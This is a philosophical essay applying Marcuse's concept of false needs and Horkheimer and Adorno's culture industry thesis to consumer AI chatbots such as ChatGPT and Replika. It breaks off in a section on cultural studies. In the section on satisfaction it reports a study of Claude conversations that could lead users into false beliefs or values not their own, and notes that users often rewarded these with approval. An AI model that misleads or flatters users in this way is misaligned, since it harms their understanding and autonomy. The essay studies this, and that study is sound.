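# False Needs, the Culture Industry and Consumer AI Assistants

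## Why satisfied users are not the end of the question

False needs and the culture industry are two ideas from twentieth-century German social theory about people who are content with what their society offers them. Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) held that people can find satisfaction in needs that society has imposed on them. Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Theodor Adorno (1903–1969) held that the entertainment business, which they named the culture industry, produces the demand it claims to serve. They were all writing about cars, films, radio and television, but their suspicion is also relevant to consumer AI assistants, the general chatbots and companion programs that companies offer to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. More than a billion people use these products, and at least one of the companies behind them treats that use as evidence of benefit. Whether it is depends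 on what a need is and where the users' needs came from.

### The theorists and their puzzle

Marcuse, Horkheimer and Adorno belonged to the Institute for Social Research, a centre for Marxist social theory that opened in Frankfurt in the 1920s and became the home of what people now call the Frankfurt School. Horkheimer directed it from 1930. Adorno was a philosopher and trained composer who wrote about music all his life, and Marcuse had studied philosophy with Martin Heidegger. The rise of the Nazis drove all three out of Germany and eventually to the United States. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote their chapter on the culture industry in Los Angeles, near the Hollywood studios. They returned to Frankfurt after the war, while Marcuse stayed in America.

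Karl Marx expected workers in the most advanced capitalist countries to see that the system worked against them and to overthrow it. By the 1960s, this had not happened in the United States or Western Europe. Fear can explain why people put up with a dictatorship, but it does not explain why an American electrician in 1960, who has a car, a television set and a vote and sincerely says he likes his life, accepts the system he lives under. *One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964) calls this condition a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom".

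Marcuse used "unfreedom" to mean that people had no effective control over the economy or politics, and that mass communication had absorbed their own thinking. His standard for freedom was demanding, since he thought economic freedom would mean not having to earn a living at all. Someone who thinks that a vote, a union and a choice of employers make the electrician free enough will not find his contentment puzzling, because he got what he wanted.

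Marcuse did not think the electrician was lying or mistaken about his own pleasure. He called the new way of life a good one, "much better than before", and thought people stayed in it for that reason. When living standards keep rising, refusing to go along looks pointless and also brings disadvantages.

Marcuse argued that the conditioning began long before television, so viewers were already shaped by it when they started watching. This was his answer to the objection that he overrated the media and that people would have wanted the same things without any prompting. But if nobody can point to a time before the conditioning, nobody can compare what people wanted before and after it. Assistants are easier to study in this respect because ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, and nearly every adult who uses it can remember managing without it.

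### Needs, wants and preferences

A woman who has slept badly for a month needs sleep, wants a sleeping pill, and at the pharmacy prefers the brand she has seen on television to the cheaper one beside it.

A need is something a person requires for some end. People need sleep for their health, whether or not they have ever thought about it. A claim about needs is therefore incomplete without an end. Freedom and a life that goes well are harder to accept as ends than survival and health, and much of the dispute over false needs is about which ends count.

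A want is a state of mind, and the woman is the best authority on whether she has it. A preference is even more limited than a want, because it ranks only the options the shop offers her. She could prefer one box to the other while wanting neither very much.

The customer may leave the pharmacy pleased, with her preference and her want both satisfied, and still be sleeping badly a month later because the real trouble was the night shift. Everyday speech blurs the difference between wants and needs, since people say "I need a coffee" when they mean that they want one. Marcuse also used "need" loosely. He called needs false when particular social interests impose them on people and they perpetuate toil, aggression, misery or injustice, however pleasant they are to satisfy. His examples include the need to relax and have fun as advertisements suggest, and many of them would count as wants in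 the pharmacy example.

### How companies make an assistant

To build an assistant, a company first pretrains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which makes it able to continue almost any passage. The company then trains the network to behave like an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, human feedback training. People judge different answers, and the company uses their judgements to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people favour. It then trains the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Companies now also write down principles for their assistants, in documents they call constitutions or model specifications, and generate training examples from those documents, but human feedback still plays a central part.

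Values enter an assistant through its written principles and through feedback from raters. A company writing the principles can decide how bluntly the assistant should contradict a user, or whether it should suggest that a lonely user call a friend. Feedback settles such matters less openly, because training makes the answers raters dislike rarer, whatever their reasons for disliking them. Sharma and colleagues note that most of this feedback captures short-term preferences. When a rater prefers the more soothing of two answers, that choice doesn't show whether anyone needed soothing.

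The result reaches a very large audience. In late September, Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, Google's Gemini and Meta AI have each reached a billion users a month by their makers' counts, though both are built into products that people already had, such as Android phones and WhatsApp.

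Companies' own user counts deserve some caution. Sensor Tower, a firm that applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. It estimated 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and about 245 million for Claude. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their method could count one person more than once, for instance someone who has two accounts or clears their browser's cookies. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) raised the point again in December. Even if the companies' counts are far too high, hundreds of millions of people use these assistants regularly.

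People also use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts and found that six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, which makes Marcuse's theory harder to apply unchanged, since he developed it for the affluent societies of his day. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that roughly one weekly user in twelve pays. Payment is a stronger sign of approval than free use, but the 100 million paying subscribers include business subscriptions, where the satisfied party may be the employer.

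### The argument from satisfaction

Coming back to a product is one form of reported satisfaction, which covers whatever users say or signal in approval of an assistant, through ratings, surveys or continued use. An argument runs from reported satisfaction to a conclusion about authority:

1. Users report satisfaction with AI assistants.
2. Reported satisfaction shows that the assistants meet their users' needs.
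3. Meeting people's needs supports the makers' claim to decide what assistants value.

If all three premises hold, then users' satisfaction supports the makers' claim to decide what assistants value.

Few people would state the argument so baldly, but parts of it appear in what companies write. In its account of adoption, OpenAI goes from the finding that people are working ChatGPT into their daily lives to "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity", and joins the two with "in other words". This step relies on premise 2, since the data are counts of users, messages and tasks, and the conclusion is about benefit.

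Something close to premise 3 appears in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an announcement about the advertising that helps to fund ChatGPT's free version. OpenAI writes that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience have stayed strong during the rollout, and that this gives it the confidence to expand. This follows the same pattern of reasoning as premise 3, because it uses users' reactions to justify a decision about the product. But the decision concerns advertising, which OpenAI says has no influence on ChatGPT's answers, and it would be unfair to read the announcement as a claim to authority over the assistant's values.

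The argument is stronger than it may look. Users know their own lives, and a company that overrode their approval to follow its own theory of their needs would alarm most people more than one that listened to them. The word "supports" also makes premise 3 a modest claim, so a defender can say that satisfaction counts for something without saying that it settles who should decide.

Marcuse, Horkheimer and Adorno would accept premise 1, since they never denied that people enjoy what they get. They would dispute premise 2, because a person can take real pleasure in satisfying a need that others instilled for their own purposes, and that pleasure does not show that the person's life is going any better.

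If that is right, premise 3 is also doubtful, because the makers lose their evidence that they meet people's needs, and with it the basis for their claim to authority. Even if an assistant does meet a need, its makers may have created that need. Meeting it would not then justify their authority, just as nobody would put a glazier in charge of the town's buildings for supplying glass in the morning to replace windows he had broken at night.

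There is some direct evidence that users can approve of conversations that serve them badly. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom then worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions out of line with their values. They also examined conversations on which users had left feedback, and those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

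The finding counts against premise 2 as a general rule, but it is limited. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The ratings mostly concern what a conversation could do to someone, because the researchers could seldom see what users went on to think or do. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the thumbs-up might reflect a robust human desire to defer. In that case some of these users were getting what they wanted, but the question of whether they needed it would remain open.

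### Ana, Ben and Chen

Three invented users put premise 2 under different kinds of strain.

Ana lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every night before she goes to sleep. She says she needs it, and she has given the app five stars. She may need it for company, a need she had before she installed the app, and then it makes sense to ask how well the conversations meet that need. Or she may need it because she can no longer settle at night without this particular app, in which case the app created the need it now meets. Her five-star rating fits either explanation, and she may not know which is true.

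Ben no longer wants to write any personal message himself. An assistant drafts his birthday greetings, his apologies and his letter to a friend whose father has died, and Ben presses send. Unlike Ana, he makes no claim about needs. He has lost a want he used to have. Asking for help with writing is common. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of research by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, puts writing at 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. Going as far as Ben is less common, but it happens. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over fifty or more exchanges and seem to have sent what they got almost unchanged. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Ben has no regrets, so anyone who thinks that something has gone wrong in his life will have to explain what it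 is without relying on any complaint from him.

Chen has moved to a country whose language he does not know, and he uses an assistant to read letters from his landlord and the tax office. No AI company created this need. The letters would have arrived anyway, and without the assistant he would have paid a translator or asked a neighbour. Marcuse's suspicion hardly applies here. Yet even Chen's satisfaction is poor evidence that his need is met. He cannot read the original, so a fluent mistranslation would please him as much as a correct one, at least until it led to a fine. Better evidence is that he paid the right amount on the right day, and his rating of the assistant is useful only to the extent that it matches outcomes like this.

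## Marcuse's definition of true and false needs

Whether Ana has a false need for her nightly chats depends on what Marcuse meant by the phrase. He explained it in a few paragraphs near the start of *One-Dimensional Man*, and those paragraphs mix several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Origin, function, judgement and feeling

Marcuse described false needs by their origin, as needs that particular social interests impose on people, and by their function, as needs that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He did not say whether a need must fit both descriptions to be false, or whether he thought any need that fit one would also fit the other.

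The interests are "particular" in that they belong to a group, such as an industry or a ruling class, and not to everybody. A carmaker imposes a need in this sense when it brings out a new model every autumn and advertises it until last year's looks shabby, because it profits from the owners' discontent.

Social influence alone cannot make a need false. Marcuse held that, above the biological level, society has always shaped what people need, how strongly they need it and what satisfies the need. For example, people came to need alarm clocks when employers expected them at a fixed hour. He called such needs historical, and if a social origin were enough to make them false, the need to read would be false too. He also wrote that liberation would replace one system of conditioning with another, and false needs with true ones. So even true needs would come from conditioning, and what matters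 about a need's origin is whose interest the conditioning serves.

A need perpetuates toil or misery when acting on it helps to keep the toil or misery going. A sleeping pill lets the woman in the pharmacy carry on working nights, so it helps to keep her in the job that made her want it. The harm can also fall on someone else. Marcuse mentioned people whose misery makes another person's satisfaction possible, so a man could have a false need that does him no harm.

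Marcuse wrote that nobody has to protect the happiness that false needs bring if it stunts people's ability to see what is wrong with their society and to put it right. If someone satisfies a false need and still sees clearly what is wrong, the passage gives no reason to disregard their happiness.

Marcuse called the result of satisfying false needs "euphoria in unhappiness". Both can be real at once, because the euphoria is a feeling and the unhappiness is the condition a person is in. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he applied the same idea to whole populations, arguing that a society is no less irrational because most people accept it. But this shows only that satisfaction doesn't prove a person is well off. Anyone who claims that a contented person is badly off still needs separate evidence of the bad condition.

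### Vital needs, and needs of one's own

For Marcuse, the only needs with an unqualified claim to satisfaction are the vital ones, for food, clothing and lodging "at the attainable level of culture". That phrase makes even vital needs depend on history. A cold room with a shared tap may have been decent lodging in a poor country two hundred years ago, but not in a country that could easily heat and plumb every home.

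Marcuse's true needs include more than the vital ones. Vital needs have an unqualified claim to be satisfied, which holds in all circumstances, while the claims of other needs depend on what must be given up to satisfy them and who benefits. Medicine, friendship and music are missing from his list of vital needs, but he can hardly have thought that the need for medicine was false. He ranked needs by how far they serve the best development of everyone with the resources available, a standard that has its own problems. He also thought that people in affluent societies barely feel some of their true needs, above all the need for a different kind of life, because their society suppresses those needs.

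Marcuse argued that embracing a need that began with somebody else's plans does not make it one's own. However closely people identify with a repressive need, he wrote, it remains the product of a society with an interest in repression. He reasoned that successful conditioning would produce this kind of identification. When Americans found "their soul in their automobile", he took it as a sign of how well society's controls worked.

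This reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than the one Marcuse drew. If free people and conditioned people both identify with their needs, then identifying with a need isn't evidence either way, and it doesn't follow that people can never make a need with a bad origin their own. If a mill owner in the 1880s started a brass band to keep his workers away from union meetings, the band might have outlived the mill, and the workers' great-grandchildren might now play in it every week and be miserable without it. It seems perverse to tell them that this need is still the mill owner's. Marcuse would have to hold that a need's origin permanently determines what kind of need it is, and he gave no argument for that.

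### The idea before 1964

Marcuse had been using the distinction for a quarter of a century by then. In *On Hedonism* (1938), which he later reprinted in *Negations* (1968), he traced it to Plato. Plato had observed that people feel real pleasure whether they are sick or healthy, good or bad, so the feeling alone cannot be the highest good. He compared pleasures to beliefs. Just as someone can really hold a false belief, they can really feel a pleasure that is false because the thing they enjoy is not enjoyable in itself.

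Marcuse kept the comparison but changed the test to whether satisfying a want could fulfil what people are capable of at the stage their society has reached. His examples of false pleasures included humiliating another person, submitting to a stronger will, making meaningless sacrifices and being heroic in war. He wrote that these pleasures are false because the drives behind them make people "less free, blinder, and more wretched than they have to be".

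The words "than they have to be" mean that whether a need is false depends on what is possible. Marcuse thought it was legitimate to criticize people's happiness only once a better society was achievable. He called it a blessing that a society like his had any happiness at all, because it kept people from despair, and he objected to stern moralists who attacked it.

Marcuse wrote the earlier essay in exile from Nazi Germany, and the harm in most of its examples is obvious, though it also mentions sport and films as substitutes that teach people to put up with their lot. By 1964 his examples were as mild as relaxing and having fun. The harm in an evening of television can't be seen directly, so he needed a longer chain of causes to explain it.

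He supplied part of it in *Eros and Civilization* (1955), where he reworked Sigmund Freud's theory that civilised life forces people to hold back their instincts. Freud's explanation was scarcity: the world does not provide enough for everyone, so people have to work and put off pleasure. Marcuse replied that much of the restraint comes from the way societies have shared out the scarcity and the work. He distinguished two kinds of repression:

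- **Basic repression** is the restraint of instincts without which human beings could not live together in a civilisation at all.
- **Surplus repression** is the additional restraint that social domination requires.

Marcuse used "domination" to mean power that a group uses to keep itself in a privileged position. He contrasted it with rational authority, which rests on knowledge and is limited to what the common task requires. A crane driver who stops work because the site manager says the wind is too strong is obeying rational authority. If six hours of work a day would keep everybody in comfort, but she works ten because the owners profit from the other four, the extra hours involve surplus repression.

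This explains how even relaxation could be a false need. Marcuse calculated that a person who spent ten hours a day on work and travel, and another ten on sleeping and eating, had four hours free. Dull work leaves such a person fit only for passive rest, which prepares them for more dull work. He wrote that they may be "exuberantly happy" in their free time, and this happiness helps sustain the long working day by keeping them going. Marcuse argued that if surplus repression ended, people would still work but would no longer organise their whole existence around it.

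"Toil" in the 1964 definition therefore makes most sense as the avoidable part of work. If all work counted as toil, even the need for bread would be a false need, because bakers have to work to meet it.

Surplus repression also explains the phrase "democratic unfreedom", which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* refers to people's free acceptance of that repression. The same entry quotes a criticism by Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian of power, who thought that Marcuse gave repression too large a role. Foucault said that power would be fragile if it could only forbid things, and that it is strong because it also produces desires. This is a stronger objection to the theory of 1955 than to the definition of 1964, since a company that implants a need is producing a desire. But it also makes a need's origin a less promising test of whether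 the need is true, because if power influences every desire, nobody can identify true needs by looking for desires it hasn't influenced.

### When origin and function come apart

The brass band has a suspect origin but does no harm. A need can also do harm without such an origin. When two families keep up a blood feud, each killing leaves the survivors with a need for revenge, and acting on it perpetuates aggression and misery. Yet no industry or ruling class created that need, and both families are worse off for it.

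| | Acting on the need perpetuates toil, aggression, misery or injustice | Acting on the need does no such harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A particular interest imposed it** | A driver's need for this year's car, which advertising created and overtime pays for | The great-grandchildren's need to play in the mill owner's band |
| **No particular interest imposed it** | The feuding families' need for revenge | A lonely person's need for a friend |

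Marcuse must call the driver's need false, but he has no grounds for calling the need for a friend false. His verdict on the band and the feud depends on how he combines a need's origin with its function. Shieber (2024), in *Heteronomy, Repression, and Collective Wisdom*, finds two readings of the distinction between true and false needs. On the Heteronomy Reading, false needs are false because they come from outside the person's control, which would count against the band. On the Repression Reading, they are false because of their part in repression, which would count against the feud. Shieber argues for the Repression Reading, drawing on the philosophers Michelle Maiese and Robert Hanna's thesis about how social institutions shape people's minds. If institutions shape everyone's mind, outside influence is too common to distinguish false needs from true ones.

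Another possible reading counts a need as false only if both its origin and its function are bad. This is probably the most literal reading of the 1964 sentence, and it would make the driver's need the only false one in the table.

Marcuse's work as a whole gives more support to judging needs by their function than by their origin. In 1938 he called certain pleasures false because of what the drives behind them did to people, and the need for revenge would easily qualify. He also accepted that true needs would come from conditioning, so conditioning cannot be what makes a need false. He should therefore have called the need for revenge false but not the need for the band, even though he wrote that needs remain what they were from the beginning.

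Marcuse might have replied that such mixed cases hardly ever occur, because in a society as thoroughly organised as he believed his to be, the needs that powerful groups implant usually serve those groups, and harmful needs have usually been implanted by somebody. That may be true of many needs, but it is a factual claim that would have to be checked for each one. A need's origin still affects how much credit a supplier deserves for meeting it, as it did for the glazier who broke the windows.

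### Addiction, error and bad taste

An addict finds it hard to stop and often wants to, whereas the driver with the new car could give it up tomorrow but sees no reason to. Better planning would not free him from a false need either. In 1938 Marcuse distinguished people's true interest from prudence, which gives up a pleasure today for a larger or safer one later. He thought someone who calculates well can at best choose "the better false happiness". A need can, however, be both false and an addiction. If a tobacco company sets out to get people smoking and profits from a habit that makes them ill, their need for cigarettes is both.

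False needs are also different from mistakes about products. A man who takes vitamin pills to cure his baldness will stop wanting them once he learns that they don't work. But the driver's car is as fast and comfortable as the brochure promised, and he would want it just as much after reading every test report. Any ignorance on his part is about his society. He may not realise, for instance, that people could work much less and live just as well. The word "false" is misleading, because a need isn't a statement. Marcuse used it to describe the conditions that a need comes from and helps to maintain.

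Marcuse's definition of false needs does not mention the quality of what people want, though his remarks about hi-fi sets and split-level homes can sound like simple dislike of the way Americans lived. A woman who loves sentimental ballads and hurts nobody by listening to them has no false need, even if the ballads are bad. A banker who needs the best box at the opera to show that he outranks his colleagues may well have one, if the display feeds a rivalry that keeps them all working until ten at night. Marcuse had also defended bodily pleasure, in *On Hedonism*, against philosophers who looked down on it.

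The suspicion of snobbery is fairer when applied to Marcuse's claim that *most* of the prevailing needs to relax and have fun are false. He described how such needs could perpetuate toil, but he never measured how much less people would work without them.

### What a verdict on Ana, Ben and Chen would take

Anyone who wants to apply the definition to a particular user needs to know at least four things:

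1. What exactly the person needs, and whether they needed it before the product existed.
2. Who brought the need about, if anyone did, and what they gain from it.
3. What the person keeps going by acting on the need, in their own life and in other people's.
4. What else would have been possible with the money, time and technology that their society has.

The last item reflects Marcuse's demand, in the introduction to his book, that critics show empirically how a society could use its resources to make life better. Another question is whether the satisfaction leaves people less able to see what is wrong, and the answer affects how much weight their happiness deserves.

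Chen's need seems easy to classify as true, since no AI company created it and reading the landlord's letters helps him keep his lodging, which is a vital need. But suppose the tax office could cheaply write to people in ten languages and doesn't, because newcomers now have assistants. By relying on his assistant, Chen then helps to perpetuate a small injustice. Calling his need false for that reason would be absurd, but Marcuse's definition allows it if a need's function alone decides whether it is false. Marcuse never said how much a need must contribute to a bad arrangement before it counts as false, and almost anything that makes a bad arrangement bearable also helps it last.

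Ben fits the definition badly, because the main change in him is that he has lost a want. Marcuse did complain about missing needs, but he meant needs that demand liberation, and the wish to write one's own birthday greetings is hard to count among them. Ben does have a new need for someone to write for him. The company may have encouraged it with prompts and suggestions, or he may always have hated writing letters. Either way, the assistant saves him effort, and nothing in the story so far adds to anybody's misery. That could change if his friends felt cheated when they found out, or if his employer began to expect three times as many messages from staff with assistants. Without such facts, Ben has no false need in Marcuse's sense.

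If Ana simply needs company, her need is older than the app and is not false. If she needs this particular app, it matters whether she could settle at night before she installed it, whether its makers designed it to be hard to give up and earn more when it is, and whether the chats replace people she could be seeing. A need that the app created but that leaves the rest of her life as it was belongs with the brass band. A need that keeps her lonely in a town where she could have had friends is false on every reading, and her contentment is then euphoria in unhappiness. If there is nobody she could be seeing, the app may not be making her more wretched than she has to be.

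Ana can say how she used to sleep, and her calendar would show whether she goes out less than she did. The company's design documents and accounts would show what it was trying to achieve and what it earns from users like her. It is much harder to find out what her evenings would be like now if she had never installed the app, because that would require comparing her with similar people who never installed it.

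## The culture industry thesis

Marcuse's definition does not explain how a business could impose a need on anyone. Twenty years before he published it, Horkheimer and Adorno had tried in *The Culture Industry* (1944) to show how a business can change what people want and then present the change as their own wish. That text became a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), and they admitted in the preface that it was even more fragmentary than the rest of the book.

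In drafts of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno used the term "mass culture". Adorno recalled in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, a talk from 1963, that they dropped it because it suggested a culture that the masses create for themselves. By "culture industry" they meant culture that businesses plan from above and tailor to mass consumption. Adorno warned against taking "industry" too literally, since it referred to standard products and efficient distribution more than to factories.

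The chapter runs together claims about products, audiences and owners, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### Standard products and sorted customers

Adorno and Horkheimer complained that as soon as a film starts, anyone can tell how it will end and which characters will come out well. The scenes in between, such as the hero's brief disgrace, are ready-made parts that a scriptwriter can slot in anywhere.

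Adorno had already described this standardization more precisely in *On Popular Music* (1941). The chorus of an American hit had thirty-two bars and a range of one octave and one note. Each part began and ended with standard harmonies, whatever happened in between. He also suggested testing a piece by taking out a detail. A theme from the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony means little alone, because it gets its character from the music around it. But the start of one hit's chorus could replace the start of another's, and the song would make as much sense as before. A standardized piece can therefore be complicated, and Adorno thought that many hits had tunes harder to follow than most of Haydn's.

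Unlike carmakers, songwriters save no money by standardizing their work, and Adorno traced the thirty-two-bar pattern to imitation instead. When a song succeeded, songwriters wrote hundreds of others like it. The most successful patterns "froze" once a few large companies controlled promotion and shut out songs that broke the rules. This account gives listeners a larger role than the 1944 chapter does, because their choices helped to select the patterns.

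The companies did offer variety, but Adorno and Horkheimer thought it classified customers more than it distinguished products. Studios made A films and B films, magazines printed stories for different price ranges, and market researchers divided consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on their charts. Everyone was supposed to pick, as if spontaneously, the product meant for their type. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the difference between Chrysler's cars and General Motors' was basically illusory, as any child with a keen interest in cars could see. Buyers might have disagreed if one company's cars were less reliable. But the broader claim can survive some real differences between cars, as long as the companies divided buyers more sharply than they varied the cars.

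Adorno thought the industry had to hide the sameness of its products because people might object if they noticed it. He called the disguise pseudo-individualization, surface variety that makes standardized products feel personally chosen. His main example in *On Popular Music* was the jazz "break", a short passage in which a player seems free to do anything. He argued that the harmonic scheme had already determined how the passage would end, so the player could only decorate a familiar ending. He thought labels also disguised sameness, since fans took sides between swing and "sweet" music, or between the bandleaders Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo, when in his view the material was fundamentally identical. He compared popular music to a multiple-choice questionnaire, in which people choose among options they didn't write.

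The 1944 chapter likens the individuality of film stars to that of Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre. The comparison works against the chapter's argument, because those fractions determine which key opens a door, so small differences can matter a great deal. To show that a difference is only pseudo-individual, a critic has to show that it changes nothing the customer cares about, and a fan of Goodman's could reply that it affects how much they enjoy the evening.

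### Doing the customer's schematising

The chapter's boldest claim is that industry now does the customer's "schematising for him". The term comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind must bring the impressions of the senses under concepts. To see a brown, moving shape as a dog, a person needs a rule that connects the concept of a dog with the many ways dogs can look. Kant called such a rule a schema and thought that people apply it without knowing how. In Adorno and Horkheimer's account, a practised listener guesses what is coming when a hit song begins and feels flattered when it comes. A sound film presents facts so quickly that a viewer who stops to think will miss some of them.

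Taken literally, the claim is false, because Kant was describing what makes any experience possible, and no studio can supply that. Viewers still have to recognise a horse before they can follow a western. The analogy supports a smaller claim, that people who have learned a formula stop working out for themselves what a story means. Horkheimer and Adorno inferred this claim about viewers' minds from the films. They wrote that there was no need to look for psychological mechanisms, because the nature of the products explained the audience's loss of imagination.

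Adorno described a related technique in "Service to the customer", a passage of *Minima Moralia* that Verso Books has reprinted as *Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression*. He wrote that the industry counterfeits its customers' reactions more than it adapts to them. It behaves like an adult who hands a child a dubious present while making the delighted noises the child is supposed to make. He compared even a film star's close-up to a shout of "how super!" The recorded laughter on later television comedies is a plainer example, since viewers hear other people laugh before they have decided whether a joke is funny. Adorno added that the industry could usually count on real agreement and only had to keep repeating it.

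### The circle of retroactive need

Film and radio executives had an explanation for the sameness of what they made. Millions of people took part, they said, so mass production was unavoidable, and its standards came from consumers' needs in the first place, which was why consumers accepted them so readily. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that this described one part of a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". The circle has four steps:

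1. A few companies decide what to offer.
2. People who see and hear little else get used to it and come to enjoy it.
3. They buy tickets, and the companies record the sales.
4. The companies cite the sales as proof of what people wanted all along, and make more of the same.

In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, the culture industry creates a need and then claims that the need existed before the supply. When the public calls for Mickey Rooney instead of the tragic Greta Garbo, they wrote, the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired".

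Adorno had described how the second step works in music. Publishers "plugged" a song by getting it played repeatedly on the radio, often announced as the latest smash hit, and listeners took the repetition as a sign that other people liked it. Adorno claimed that almost any song could succeed this way if publishers, bands, radio and film cooperated, provided that it had one memorable feature and was otherwise conventional. This is a strong prediction, since it implies that a well-connected publisher should hardly ever have a flop.

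Horkheimer and Adorno accepted that companies study demand and respond to it. They even dated the film industry's expansion to its decision, shortly before the First World War, to follow the public's needs as the box office recorded them. Evidence that studios give people what they want therefore neither refutes nor confirms their thesis, since Mickey Rooney would have filled theatres whether audiences had always wanted somebody like him or the studios had taught them to. Only a comparison could settle the matter, for instance with places where the supply was different. They did mention that public funding had sheltered German theatres and orchestras from the market before the Nazis, but they used this to explain the freedom of German artists, not to show that German audiences had come to like different things.

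In the strongest version of the thesis, the industry creates demand out of nothing. Adorno later defended a weaker version in ["Free Time"], an essay in the collection *The Culture Industry*. He said camping began as the youth movements' protest against dull middle-class life. Manufacturers could not have forced people to buy tents and camper vans if those people had not already longed to get away. Business then took that longing, extended it and sold it back to them. This version is easier to believe, but it also makes the supplier's excuse partly true, because the longing came first and the trade then attached it to equipment.

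In the chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that the public's attitude, which "ostensibly and actually favours" the culture industry, is "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". By including "actually", they conceded that the approval was sincere. Radio, unlike the telephone, gave listeners no way to answer, and professionals used talent scouts and studio competitions to select the members of the public who got on the air. Public approval cannot justify what the industry supplies if that supply produced the approval.

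Retroactive need, a demand that a supplier creates and then cites as justification, discredits only a supplier who has no other reason to give. A piano teacher whose pupils arrive indifferent to Bach and leave loving him may mention their enthusiasm to the next parent who enquires. Nobody should object, because she had reasons for teaching Bach before any of her pupils liked him.

The teacher also distinguishes this thesis from Marcuse's. Horkheimer and Adorno's is about how demand is produced, while Marcuse's is about which demands deserve satisfaction, and a person can hold either without the other. Someone may believe that snack companies created the craving for cheese-flavoured crisps and see no harm in people enjoying them. Someone else may condemn the feuding families' need for revenge even though no industry produced it.

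### Broken promises and knowing customers

Horkheimer and Adorno argued that the culture industry never delivers what it promises. Films showed the heroine's clinging sweater and the athlete's bare chest, while the Hays Office, Hollywood's own censor, made sure that films showed nothing more explicit. They compared the escape that films offered to an elopement in a cartoon where the girl's father holds the ladder. People went to the cinema to recover from mechanical work and found entertainment that was just as mechanical.

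The same chapter also contains counterevidence. Adorno and Horkheimer noticed that a housewife could sit in a dark cinema for a few hours with nobody watching her, and that unemployed people found cinemas cool in summer and warm in winter. These comforts had nothing to do with the films, but the people who enjoyed them got what they came for. That makes it hard to believe Adorno and Horkheimer's suggestion that consumers would lose little if most cinemas closed. Whether a product gives people what they sought in it depends on what each of them was seeking. Adorno also took up this question in his theses on need.

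Horkheimer and Adorno thought that the culture industry's products, which consisted mainly of promises, had merged with advertising. In their account, every film close-up advertised the star's name, every hit song promoted its own tune, and a reader glancing through *Life* or *Fortune* could scarcely tell the articles from the advertisements. They argued that advertising had once told buyers what was on the market, but that its cost now kept small competitors out.

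The chapter ends with the claim that consumers see through the products and still feel that they have to buy them. This is hard to reconcile with its description of viewers who react automatically, and Adorno returned to the tension for the rest of his life. In 1941 he had written that fans of swing must will themselves to stay enthusiastic, because they half know that something about their pleasure is "phony". In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* he suggested that people want a deception they can see through, since they sense that their lives would be unbearable without these satisfactions.

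Adorno eventually had some data on how people respond to the culture industry, from a study of the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg. Every medium in Germany covered the wedding at length, and the Institute for Social Research interviewed members of the public about it. Adorno and his colleagues expected people to take the event as seriously as the magazines did. The interviewers asked for immediate reactions and then, as a check, asked what political importance the wedding had. Many of the people who had watched it breathlessly were quite realistic about how little it mattered. Adorno called the original expectation "too simplistic" and concluded that people accept what the culture industry offers "with a kind of reservation". He gave no proportions, and the institute had put off the full analysis, so the study shows that such reservations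 exist but not how common they are.

By 1963 Adorno had conceded that the industry could hardly exist without adapting to the masses, and that research had not yet produced an "airtight case" that particular products made people regress. He still maintained that the customer is the industry's object, not its king, and that the industry hinders the development of people who can judge for themselves, whom a democracy needs. In place of the missing evidence he offered a proverb about steady drops hollowing a stone, which describes how a small effect could accumulate but doesn't show that there is one.

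### Audiences that interpret and resist

From the 1970s, scholars in the new field of cultural studies argued that Horkheimer and Adorno had left out what audiences do. Stuart Hall, who directed the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies in Birmingham, wrote in *Encoding/Decoding* (1980) that "if no 'meaning' is taken, there can be no 'consumption'". Broadcasters build a point of view into a programme, but viewers have to interpret it and may accept that point of view, adjust it to their own circumstances or reject it. In an essay published a year later, Hall wrote that it was "deeply unsocialist" to see working people as "cultural dopes", as Pace (2025) recounts in *Against Cultural Populism*. According to Cultural Studies Now (2011), a blog that summarises the essay, Hall also rejected the idea of popular culture as the authentic voice of the working class, and treated it as a field on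 which social forces struggle over meaning.

The media scholar John Fiske went much further. He wrote in 1989 that "popular culture is made by the people, not produced by the culture industry", and described some acts of consumption as guerrilla warfare against dominant values.

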